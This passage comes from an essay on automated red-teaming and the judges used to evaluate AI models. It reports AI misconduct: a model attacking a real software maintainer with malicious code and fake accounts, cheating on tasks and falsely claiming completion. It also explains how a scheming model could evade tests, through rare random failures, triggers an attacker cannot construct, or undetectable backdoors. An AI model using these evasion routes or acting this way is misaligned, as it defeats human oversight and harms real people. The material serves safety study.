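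This works only if the judge remains trustworthy even when the target is not. Developers can use an earlier version they already trust to judge each new version, an approach Google DeepMind calls bootstrapping. This depends on the new version not becoming able to deceive the old one between checks. If a check finds a problem, developers can go back through the saved versions to find where it began and retrain from just before that point. The judge is always a version behind the target, however, so people and extra computing power have to compensate.

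The judge's estimates also have to be right when it declares a model safe. If the model is unsafe, some description must exist that would convince the judge of this, and the attacker must be able to find it fairly easily. A judge that improves only on average may not meet these conditions. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* raises the possibility that worst-case robustness will keep lagging behind average performance, which would leave the judge with weak points even as its ordinary verdicts improved.

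Google DeepMind recommends using different techniques for training and for the final checks, even if a single process seems to work. Its reason is that when training against a judge makes bad behaviour disappear, the model may have improved, or it may have learned to misbehave in ways the judge can't detect.

A developer could test the reply by planting failures, as in OpenAI's plan, in several generations of models and comparing the share the combined process catches in each. If the share held steady as the models became much more capable, it would be good evidence that search and judgment improve together. If it fell, she could check, for each missed failure, whether the attacker never triggered it or the judge saw it and passed it. She would then know which of the two to work on.

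## The view that passing tests is weak evidence about a capable model

A developer who tests her search by planting failures learns how well it finds similar failures. A model trying to avoid detection might make its failures harder to find than any she planted. Researchers call such a model a schemer. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research defines schemers as egregiously misaligned models that intentionally try to subvert their developers' safety measures. An assistant that recommends marzipan because it forgot about an allergy isn't scheming, even if it causes serious harm.

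In Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence*, Shlegeris imagines a developer who searches hard for inputs that make a finished model do something very bad, looks at the worst examples, and deploys the model if none of them suggests scheming. He thinks this could plausibly produce strong evidence that a model is scheming, but he doesn't expect it to produce very strong evidence that a model isn't. He assumes the methods improve steadily for a few more years, without breakthroughs.

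### What a clean result is worth

Suppose the developer thinks there is a 20% chance that her model is a schemer. She wants a procedure that blocks 95% of schemers and only 10% of other models, which would leave her with a 1% chance of deploying a schemer. How much she learns from a pass depends on its Bayes factor, the number by which it multiplies the odds that the model is safe:

P(pass | not a schemer) / P(pass | schemer)

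The likelihood ratio here is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, which Shlegeris rounds to 20. The odds against scheming were 4 to 1 before the test, and a pass raises them to 72 to 1, which leaves about a 1.4% chance that the model is a schemer.

Shlegeris thinks red-teaming might achieve a Bayes factor of 2, but that even 10 would be really hard to reach. With a factor of 2, the model would still have an 11% chance of being a schemer after passing. High factors are hard to reach because they leave little room for doubt about the method. If there is a 10% chance that schemers know a way round the tests, the factor can't be higher than 10, however well the tests work otherwise.

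A developer can learn much more from a failure than from a pass. Suppose one schemer in ten would take a staged chance to escape, and one other model in a thousand would do so by accident. If the model tries to escape, the odds that it is a schemer go up a hundredfold. If it doesn't, they go down by only about a tenth. These figures are invented, but the asymmetry is realistic, because a schemer that saw a chance to escape might do several incriminating things at once, such as exploiting a bug, lying about what its code does and sending a message to another copy of itself. The weakest schemers might also be careless enough to fall for simple traps.

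*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) sketches how a developer might argue that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by scheming. Shlegeris, a co-author, thinks red-teaming alone would be a poor basis for such a safety case. He has more confidence in arguments that the model is incapable of the harm, or that other safeguards would contain it.

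### How a schemer could pass

One strategy is to misbehave only on inputs that nobody could plausibly have made up. Shlegeris describes a model that does machine-learning research inside a company. It might wait until its context (the text it has in view) is at least a million tokens, or words and parts of words, long. It might also wait for papers published after its training and for the results of experiments it ran itself. Faking all this might take a huge amount of work, and the model might spot details that don't fit, as with Hilton's newspapers from 2032.

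A model could also pass tests in a similar way without planning to. If it takes only the opportunities to misbehave that seem safe, a short test won't give it enough context to judge that one is safe, and a long test may look fake. The developer also can't safely ask the model to write its own tests, because a scheming model might deliberately include signs that they are tests. She may have to use a weaker model as the attacker, which is a problem for the premise that attackers keep pace with their targets.

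The other strategy is to fail rarely and at random, as Ziegler described. Shlegeris thinks a developer can probably test a model on about 0.1% as many inputs as it will receive in deployment. For a model that will do ten million tasks, that is 10,000 tests. If the model misbehaves on one task in a million, it has about a 1% chance of getting caught in testing, but it will misbehave about ten times in deployment. This strategy works even if the model can't tell a test from real use. It doesn't work if the model will have only a few chances to do serious damage, because it would have to pass up most of them.

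Both strategies require a model that can work out what to do and then do it reliably in every conversation. Shlegeris thinks it fairly likely that the first AI systems able to transform society will be capable of this.

Searching harder may not help much. Most models misbehave if an attacker pushes them hard enough, so a powerful search will find bad behaviour whether or not the model is a schemer. AgenticRed's near-perfect success rates, for example, are no reason to think that its targets were scheming. The developer could look for bad behaviour that is coherent and directed at a goal, but a search that selects for this may also find it in a model that isn't scheming. Similarly, a security hole in code a model writes could be sabotage or an ordinary mistake. A company that wants to deploy can probably interpret such ambiguous evidence in a way that allows it.

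Davidson, in a comment on the Alignment Forum, is more optimistic that evidence of scheming will appear if scheming exists. He argues that if weak schemers behave well, developers can have them do a lot of work on better tests for the next generation. A new model would then have to be much smarter than its predecessors to beat, on its first attempt, a test those predecessors had spent a long time designing. This seems right if the weak schemers do the work honestly, but if they leave signs for their successors, the developer may get many tests that look impressive but don't work.

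### Triggers that no search can produce

In the extreme case, a model waits for a signal that it can recognise but an attacker can't construct. Multiplying 89 by 97 is easy, but recovering those two numbers from 8,633 takes some trial and error, and the difference in difficulty becomes enormous for larger numbers. Shlegeris mentions the traditional example, RSA-2048, which is a 617-digit product of two secret primes, published as a challenge. A computer can check a proposed pair of factors almost instantly, but no publicly known method can find them with existing computers in a reasonable time.

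A model could behave perfectly unless its input contained those two factors. The developer might know that this was the trigger and still be unable to test for it. Relaxed adversarial training would overcome this problem only if someone could predict the model's response from its internals.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved a related result in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. A backdoor is a hidden rule that changes a model's output when the input carries a secret signal. In their general construction, a dishonest trainer makes the model check its input for a digital signature, which anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Without a valid signature, the model behaves exactly like the original. Someone who can only send inputs and read outputs can't feasibly find an input on which the two models differ, because that would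 require forging a signature.

Anyone who could read the model's internals might notice the signature check. But Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for some simple kinds of network, a trainer can plant a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, even someone with the finished network and its training data can't feasibly detect the backdoor.

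These theorems concern a trainer who plants a backdoor on purpose. They don't show that ordinary training produces undetectable backdoors, and the stronger result doesn't cover large language models trained in the usual way. A schemer would also need its trigger to appear in deployment, and the factors of RSA-2048 almost certainly won't unless an accomplice supplies them. The theorems do show that searching inputs can't provide a general guarantee, however good the attacker becomes. But the million-token context is a more realistic worry, because a model doing research at an AI company would encounter one in its normal work.

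### How often models suspect a test

A model that can recognise tests doesn't need an elaborate trigger. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. In 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

A model can consider that it might be in a test without being convinced that it is, and neither is misbehaviour. Anthropic's published guidance for Claude allows it to point out that it may be in a test, but asks it to behave the same way regardless. The value of the tests as evidence depends on whether it does.

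Anthropic has tried to measure this by having an investigator review each transcript from an automated audit with interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity. A judge then scores evaluation awareness from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means the awareness appears connected to a specific choice the model made. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Some of those choices may have been harmless, and others may have turned a failure into a pass.

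Outside evaluators have run into the same difficulty. According to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, gave evaluation awareness as a reason it couldn't properly assess the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) have models act as research assistants in a simulated AI lab. They check whether the models sabotage safety research, and also whether the models can tell evaluation from deployment.

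### Changing what a model believes

The best way to find out whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour is to change that awareness and see what the model does. OpenAI and Apollo Research did this in 2025 with models they had trained to reason about written rules against covert actions, a method called deliberative alignment. The training greatly reduced scheming, but *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, reports that the improvement partly reflected this awareness. Making the models more aware of a test reduced covert behaviour, and making them less aware increased it.

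Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026. In about 29% of the main behavioural tests, the model's internal activity indicated awareness of being tested, although its written reasoning didn't mention it. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed this signal, the model did somewhat worse on measures of alignment. The effect could be larger if the suppression missed other representations of that awareness.

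In a smaller experiment that changed only the prompt, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Claude models a task with a tempting way to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With that sentence, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%.

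peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The sentence may also have worked as a hint that cheating was against the rules, which would reduce cheating without the model trying to fool anyone. But another of peralice's results points the same way. Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most of the other environments built to tempt it, yet it did exploit flaws in an ordinary coding benchmark, where the opportunity was accidental. If that pattern holds up, tests with planted temptations will make the model look more honest than it is.

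### The replay of a real incident

In July 2026, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Internet access was on and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model did things outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

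In the worst case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means reaching a target by tampering with software that someone else supplies. It submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. It also tried to trick other AI coding assistants into helping. In its reasoning, it called the people it was attacking "personas".

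An obvious explanation is that Mythos 5 attacked because it thought nobody involved was real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. They took a summary from just before the attack and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with nothing to do with the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns while a simulator supplied the results of its actions. Separately, they asked it whether attacking would be acceptable.

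After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every run, even with 16 additions. It mostly stopped only when the researchers also added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, and even then it attacked in three of 25 runs.

Mythos 5 attacked a real person on the real internet, and it kept attacking in simulations where it was told the person was real. This is good evidence that a failure in a test can reflect how a model would behave outside the test. A developer who saw the attack only in simulation and dismissed it because the model seemed to think it was a game would have been wrong. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

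Mythos 5 also didn't behave like the careful schemer that Shlegeris describes. Järviniemi and colleagues think it was engaging in a form of motivated reasoning, probably to complete its task. For instance, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for AI coding assistants, which many human programmers use. The clearly invalid justifications that the researchers found all favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. A model with this problem may be fairly easy to catch, because it doesn't hide the behaviour from the tester.

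However, the additions changed only the evidence about whether the target was real. A model that thinks its target is simulated may behave worse than it would in deployment, because it expects no harm, while one that thinks someone is testing its alignment may behave better. The replay gives evidence against the first effect in Mythos 5 but doesn't test the second.

Järviniemi and colleagues looked at both kinds of awareness in a larger evaluation of eight models on 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. An auditor model ran the scenarios in AISI's version of Petri. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge and, for runs in which it didn't, the main reason stated in its reasoning.

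| Model | Tried to deliver an attack | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
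| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Neither of the two clean results is very reassuring. GPT-5.5 held back mainly because an attack looked impractical, so it might attack given an easier opportunity. Opus 5.5 gave better reasons, but the newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test than Mythos 5, which considered that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment rather than awareness of being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation.

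### More realistic tests

One reply is to make tests harder to recognise. The changes in Petri 2.0 roughly halved how often Claude models said they were in a test, though some targets then did not notice the temptation. Such realism seems to work reasonably well for some models. In AISI's 100 scenarios, most of the models concluded in fewer than 10% of runs that their tools were returning fabricated results.

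It worked much less well for GPT-6 Astra, which reached that conclusion in 89% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues left Astra out of the incident replay because it was too aware of the simulation for them to trust the results. Astra is the most recent of the three OpenAI models they tested, and each newer model was more aware of simulation than the one before. So test designers may have to keep improving their simulations just to keep them as convincing as they are now.

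The original test was the most realistic in this evidence, but it used the real internet and led to an attack on a real person. AISI no longer turns on internet access by default. Developers can't make dangerous tests as realistic as possible, because such tests are safe partly because they aren't real. Building tests from records of real usage avoids some of the artificial detail, but the consequences of the model's new actions still have to be simulated.

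### Evidence from inside the model

Another reply is to look for bad intentions directly in the model's internal activity. Apollo Research (2026) warns that evaluation awareness undermines the evidence from tests, and that more capable models will probably be better at concealing it. Access to internals could help, since readings of Mythos Preview's internal activity showed awareness that its written reasoning left out.

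Researchers have had some success finding hidden goals that they planted in models. Taylor, an AISI researcher writing in a personal capacity, says researchers can usually find such goals if the model is aware of them, for instance by examining its internals. But Taylor also thinks today's conditions may be unusually easy, and that the task will get harder as models become more capable. There are already signs of this. *Rogue AI agents* notes that in AISI's work on models that deliberately underperform, detectors trained on internal activity became less accurate with larger models and harder tasks.

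Even an accurate reading of a model's internals might not change what a company does. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that such evidence alone is unlikely to convince many people if the model has done nothing wrong. A developer would have to persuade colleagues or a regulator to withdraw a profitable model because of a pattern of activity that few of them could interpret.

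Suppressing a model's awareness of being tested and rerunning the tests partly solves this problem, because any failure that appears is something the model actually did. If the model still behaves well, that is better evidence than an ordinary pass, but only to the extent that the developer can show the suppression worked. The developer would also have to check that the suppression hadn't damaged the model in some other way, since a damaged model might fail tests that the original would have passed honestly.

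## Whether a judge can recognise the failures that matter

An attacker model could get the recipe assistant to recommend marzipan a thousand times, but the developer would learn nothing if the judge passed every reply. She could fix this by giving the judge a list of foods that contain nuts. But she could then use the same check to block bad replies before users see them, without any red-teaming.

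Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explore, Establish, Exploit* that red-teaming adds little if a developer can already identify failures easily, because she can filter them out of the training data or the model's replies. If she can't identify them easily, the attacker has no reliable target. They also found that earlier research on red-teaming rarely compared it with simple filtering.

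The dilemma is less severe when a check is practical in testing but not in use. Hong and colleagues point out that a filter may force the model to write several replies before one passes, which is expensive, and that perhaps none will pass. A human expert who needs five minutes per reply could judge a few thousand tests but not a million conversations a month. Red-teaming is therefore most useful for failures that a judge can recognise, but not quickly or cheaply enough to check every reply in use. It is much less useful when no available judge can recognise the failure.

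### Building the judge from the target's own replies

Casper and colleagues propose a three-stage method that starts without a classifier. In the exploring stage, the developer samples many of the target's replies and picks out a varied subset. In the establishing stage, people read this subset, decide what should count as a failure and label the replies, and the developer trains a classifier on their labels. In the exploiting stage, the developer uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker to draw out replies that the classifier scores as failures, with an extra reward for varied tests.

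"Explore, Establish, Exploit: Red Teaming Language Models from Scratch" describes a search for false statements from GPT-3. The researchers revised what they counted as a failure after reading the model's replies. Many statements were opinions, or were too vague or obscure to check, so they added a "neither" label alongside "true" and "false". People then labelled 20,000 statements according to common knowledge, and marked 22% as false.

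For comparison, Casper and colleagues trained another classifier on an existing collection of true and false claims, and it was right about three-quarters of the time on claims of that kind. The attacker soon found prompts for which it labelled 95% of GPT-3's replies false, but the replies had no apparent tendency to be untrue. They mostly described violent events and made no claim that could be true or false, and this classifier had no "neither" label for them. Using ChatGPT to label the 20,000 statements didn't help either. Its labels matched people's on only about a quarter of the statements that people had called false, and classifiers trained on its labels were just as easy to fool.

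With the human labels, the share of replies that the classifier labelled false rose from 30% to 74%, and most of the attacker's prompts were about American politics. Casper and colleagues count this as a success, but the evidence is thin. The 74% comes from the same classifier that was used to train the attacker, and in validation that classifier had recognised only 44% of false statements. Casper and colleagues infer that the classifier generalised, since its training data contained very little politics, but an attacker that exploits a classifier's errors would also favour subjects that were rare in its training data. Several of the published replies are garbled and hard to call true or false. New human labels on the replies the attacker elicited would be better evidence.

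The method only partly escapes the dilemma. After the second stage, the developer has a classifier that takes little compute to run, and she could use it as a filter, as Casper and colleagues suggest. Most of the gain seems to come before the attacker does anything, when people read what the target writes and learn what its failures look like. This works only for failures that people recognise on sight and that are common enough to appear in the sample. A failure that occurs in one reply in 100,000 has about an 82% chance of not appearing in a sample of 20,000.

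### How an attacker learns to fool the judge

Hong and colleagues published a more extreme case than the mis-scored reply about children and parents. Their attacker asked LLaMA2-7b-chat how to find out if a cat is a good friend, and the model politely replied that cats can't be friends with humans because they are not sentient. The classifier gave this reply a 0.987 probability of being toxic. The reply is wrong about cats, but it seems inoffensive.

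Other published examples follow the same pattern. In nearly all of them, the target says that a slightly odd question makes no sense, as its instructions told it to do. A reply that dogs and cats cannot live in the same house scored 0.91. The classifier had learned from examples of implicit hate speech, where statements about what some group can't do are presumably common. So the attacker could probably earn high scores by asking odd questions about animals and children, without finding a toxic reply.

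Hong and colleagues also asked 16 people to try to provoke the same model. In 100 attempts, nobody got a reply that scored above 0.5, which the researchers see as a sign that automated testing finds failures people overlook. But the attacker was trying to get high scores, whereas the people were trying to get toxic replies and so had no reason to ask about friendship with a cat.

The researchers checked whether their attacker had merely learned the quirks of one classifier. On replies from another target, the classifier's scores correlated strongly with those of two other classifiers (0.95 and 0.92). GPT-4 agreed that 71% of the replies the classifier flagged were toxic, though the breakdown printed beside that figure seems to imply nearer 53%. These results are moderately reassuring about that experiment. They are weaker evidence about the cat reply, because a different classifier scored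 it and because the target in the check was much easier to provoke, with GPT-4 rating over a quarter of its replies toxic. When real failures are so common, even a mediocre judge will be right about many of the replies it flags.

### Rare failures and false alarms

The same judge's alarms are much less reliable when failures are rare. The judge catches 95% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of other replies. If 100 of a million tests of the recipe assistant produced a failure, the judge would catch 95 of them but also flag 9,999 harmless replies. Fewer than one in 100 of its 10,094 alarms would be real.

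If p is the share of tests that produce real failures, c the share of failures the judge catches and f the share of harmless replies it wrongly flags, the share of alarms that are real is

p·c / (p·c + (1 − p)·f)

A judge that caught all 100 failures would barely change the result. Reducing false alarms matters far more. If the judge wrongly flagged only 0.01% of harmless replies, about half of its alarms would be real. Without that reduction, if the developer took the attack success rate at face value, she would think it was about 1% when the true rate was 0.01%.

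The judge still saves her a lot of work. At two minutes per reply, she could read every reply the judge flagged in about 340 hours. Reading the full million would take more than 33,000 hours.

This calculation assumes that the attacker doesn't learn from the scores. An attacker in training repeats whatever earns a reward, and at first about 99% of its rewards would come from the judge's mistakes. Unless those mistakes are harder to reproduce than real failures, the attacker will mostly learn to fool the judge. Rewarding novelty doesn't solve this, because the attacker can earn that reward by finding new ways to fool the judge.

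False-alarm rates can also be well above 1%. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) had models look for misbehaviour in transcripts that people had already labelled for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best models caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging (hiding one's abilities). If failures were as rare as in the recipe example and a judge caught 80% of them at this false-alarm rate, one in 626 of its alarms would be real.

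Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors are very useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but don't seem feasible where it is important to catch nearly every case. The estimate subtracts the expected false alarms. If a judge with these error rates flags 14% of transcripts, the true rate is about (14 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 12%. But this only works for fairly common failures. For a failure that occurs once in 10,000 tests, a tiny error in the assumed false-alarm rate would be larger than the failure rate itself.

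### Judging the successes again

Having more judges check each alarm helps less when the judges share more of their mistakes. In the recipe example, a second judge with the same error rates as the first but independent mistakes would leave about 90 real failures among 190 alarms. If a tenth of the first judge's false alarms were replies that every judge misreads, the second judge would leave the same 90 failures among about 1,180 alarms, and further judges would hardly improve on that.

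Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, applied this kind of check to automated attacks on three Claude models. A fast scorer flagged apparent successes, then a panel of five models from different companies judged each flagged reply. An attack counted only if at least four of the five found the reply harmful. The panel confirmed between 15.5% and 93.8% of the flagged replies, depending on the target and the attack method. Against Claude Opus 4.8, it confirmed about 55% for two of the methods but only 15.5% for a third, so relying on the first scorer would have overstated the third method's success more than sixfold.

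The number of votes required also has a large effect. The table gives the attack success rate for the two methods that Franco used on all three models.

| Judges who had to agree | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least three | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least four | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All five | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

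Fable 5 does best under every rule, which is good evidence that its lead doesn't depend on lenient judges. The order of the other two depends on the rule. The rate for Opus 4.8 is more than seven times as high under the loosest rule as under the strictest, although the replies are the same.

Individual judges confirmed between 20% and 66.5% of the flagged replies. Four of them agreed with each other on 81% to 89% of cases, while the strictest, Gemini 3.8 Flash, agreed with them only a little over half the time. Without human labels, it's impossible to tell whether Gemini missed real failures or the other four made the same mistake. Franco read a small sample by hand and found no systematic errors, but nobody has audited the verdicts at scale. About a fifth of the confirmed replies began with a refusal or a warning and then supplied what the attacker had asked for, so a judge that read only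 the opening would have missed them.

The panel saw only replies that the first scorer had flagged, so it could remove false alarms but not recover missed failures. Human checks of samples have a similar weakness. If the recipe assistant's developer reads 200 randomly chosen alarms, she will find about two real failures, enough to show her that most of the judge's alarms are false. The five failures that the judge missed are much harder to find, because they are among nearly 990,000 unflagged replies, and a random sample of 10,000 has only about a 5% chance of containing at least one.

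### AI analysts and a real incident

Judges have more trouble when the evidence is long and complicated. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three outside investigators tried to work out what the agents had done. They had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they left most of the reading to AI analysts running on GPT-5.6 Sol.

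The analysts made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. One analyst missed a large amount of data for an early chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators tried to check the work, but short passages made little sense without a lot of context, and the analysts had written well over a thousand pages.

The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-looking description. The first analyst's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR asked for a second review, and the second analyst suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the agent had approval from "the board". The board was the message board where the agents were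 planning the attack. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, compares this reasoning to excusing a bank robber because the other robbers approved the job.

In this case, a second opinion from the same model made the judgment worse. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR saw no specific case of an analyst lying but could not rule it out.

Albergotti seems to go too far in taking the episode as a sign that AI is not yet up to the job of countering AI. METR thinks that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. Better prompts helped somewhat. The judge in an ordinary automated audit also has an easier task, since it reads one transcript at a time. But as agents take on longer tasks and work in groups, the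 transcripts from audits will look more like those from the incident.

### Work that people cannot grade

METR's investigators could recognise the malicious change once they understood the context, but for some work careful reading isn't enough. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. People are good at some fuzzy tasks, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus, even though nobody can easily write down the rule. Deciding what a set of experiments implies about a model's safety is also fuzzy, but people are often wrong about such things without finding out.

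Bowkis and colleagues point out that automated red-teaming involves such decisions even when it looks routine. Somebody has to choose which behaviours to look for, construct the situations, interpret what the model did and present the results. An AI agent might test the recipe assistant only on main courses and then report that it is safe for people with nut allergies. Every verdict in the report could be correct and the conclusion still wrong, because the agent didn't test any desserts.

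Human researchers make errors like this too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect those of AI agents to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the errors that people notice. Agents may also make mistakes that wouldn't occur to a human reviewer, such as giving a test file a name that reveals to the target that it is being tested for scheming. Agents can make these errors without scheming themselves.

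The dishonesty that researchers can measure today is comparatively easy to judge. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished such a task in 29% of samples. The testers knew the tasks were impossible, so any report of success had to be false. If the task were an open research question, they would not know in advance whether a report of success was false.

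Adding up the evidence is another hard judgment. If ten experiments are independent and each doubles the odds that a model is safe, together they multiply the odds by 1,024. But they may all rely on one assumption, such as a particular theory of how models behave. If that assumption has a 10% chance of being false, and a dangerous model would then produce the same results as a safe one, the combined factor is at most about ten, as in Shlegeris's calculation. Bowkis and colleagues think AI-written research will share more of these hidden assumptions than human research does, because the agents share weights and training data.

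Critiques helped judges in several of the debate experiments and could help here too. A critic might notice that nobody had tested desserts, but somebody would still have to decide how much the omission matters and what else in the report it affects. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that debate or recursive reward modelling can handle this yet, because breaking the question into parts leaves some parts on which experts disagree, and existing methods have no good way to recombine uncertain answers that depend on one another. They still think breaking it up is worthwhile if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but whether that holds for alignment research is an open question.

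They also suggest measuring the problem by having one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team try to find them with AI help. This would test judges much as planted failures test a search.

### When the target is trained against the judge

So far, mostly the attacker has had an incentive to fool the judge, but *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* argues that the target will often have one too. The essay calls any model that developers use to train or check another model a "helper", and its best evidence that even very capable helpers may be exploitable comes from the game of Go. Researchers trained an adversary with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, a leading Go program, and it won 97% of its games against a version of KataGo that plays better than any human. Playing Go is very different from judging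 transcripts, but the result shows that a system can be superhuman in ordinary play and still have weaknesses that an opponent trained with much less computing power can find.

The essay rates the risk of several uses of helpers, and calls its ratings subjective. It rates scalable oversight as high risk because the target's reward comes from the helper, so training directly favours any behaviour that fools the helper. It rates adversarial testing as low to medium risk because a model that developers only test has no direct incentive to fool the tester and can't learn to do so by trial and error.

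This complicates the view that automated red-teaming is scalable oversight, because that view relies on feeding the failures back into training. Once a developer does so, the judge's verdicts become part of the target's training signal, and the testing takes on much of the higher risk. Even without this, there is some pressure if the developer uses the results to decide when to stop a training run or which settings to change.

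People can correct the judge as they discover its mistakes. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* considers this only a partial remedy, because training may produce new ways to fool the judge faster than people can correct it, and some behaviour will fool people too.

The developer can also keep a second judge in reserve and train neither the attacker nor the target against it, in line with Google DeepMind's advice to train and check with different techniques. If the recipe assistant's failure rate drops from 8% to 1% as measured by the first judge, but is still 6% as measured by the reserve judge, the assistant has probably learned more about passing the first judge than about nuts. She can't use the reserve judge too often, because if she keeps adjusting the assistant until it passes, she is optimising against that judge as well.

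## Whether failures found by search predict failures in real use

Suppose the judge is reliable and all 80 failures that the attacker model found in 1,000 tests of the recipe assistant are genuine. The developer still doesn't know how many of her users will encounter the same failures, because their messages differ from the attacker's.

Let f(x) be the probability that the assistant fails on input x. If p(x) is the probability of x in the deployment distribution and q(x) is the probability that the attacker writes it, then

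failure rate in use = Σ p(x)·f(x)

attack success rate = Σ q(x)·f(x)

Both sums run over every possible input. The assistant's behaviour, f, is the same in both, so any difference between the two rates comes from p and q.

### Reweighting the attacker's tests

Importance weighting converts one rate into the other. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) gives

failure rate in use = Σ q(x) · [p(x) / q(x)] · f(x)

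To estimate the failure rate in real use, average over the attacker's tests and count each failure p(x)/q(x) times, where p(x) is the probability that a user writes message x and q(x) is the probability that the attacker does. If the attacker writes a message 1,000 times as often as users do, a failure on that message counts as a thousandth of a failure.

Suppose 100 of the website's million monthly conversations combine a nut allergy with a dessert. All of the attacker's tests do, so each test has a weight of roughly 100 in a million, or 0.0001. Multiplying this by the attack success rate of 8% gives 8 failures per million conversations, or eight a month. The true number is ten. The other two might come from users who asked about pesto, which the attacker never mentioned. No weight can recover those failures, because q(x) is zero for those inputs. The formula only works if the attacker has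 some chance of writing each input on which the assistant fails.

The single weight also assumes that the attacker's dessert conversations resemble those of real users. Suppose 900 of the tests mention the allergy early in a long conversation and produce 78 of the 80 failures. The other 100 mention the allergy and the dessert in one message and produce two failures. If 90% of real users mention both in one message, the failure rate in real dessert conversations is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 8.7%, or about 2.7%. The estimate drops from eight failures a month to fewer than three, so most of the ten real failures must come from conversations that the attacker never tried.

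Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that any red-teaming method can be used to estimate a failure rate in this way if someone can compute the weights, but the weights are hard to compute. A developer can read q(x) from an attacker that is an ordinary language model, but q(x) is harder to work out when the attacker revises its messages after each reply or rolls the conversation back. Nobody knows p(x), the chance that a user writes one exact message, and it changes as people find new uses for the model.

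Small errors in the weights also compound. A weight estimate that is 20% too high for each word is about 80 million times too high for a 100-word message. Even with exact weights, the result can be very noisy, because a single message that users write often and the attacker writes rarely may count for more than all the other tests combined.

Making the attacker sound like a user reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) found that simulated customer-service conversations were closer to real ones than a set of off-topic conversations was, but that the simulated customers wrote substantially more words and took more turns than real customers.

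### What a clean result rules out

Now suppose the developer runs N tests and sees no failures. If the tests are independent and come from one distribution, she can be 95% confident that the failure rate r on that distribution is no higher than the value that solves

(1 − r)^N = 0.05

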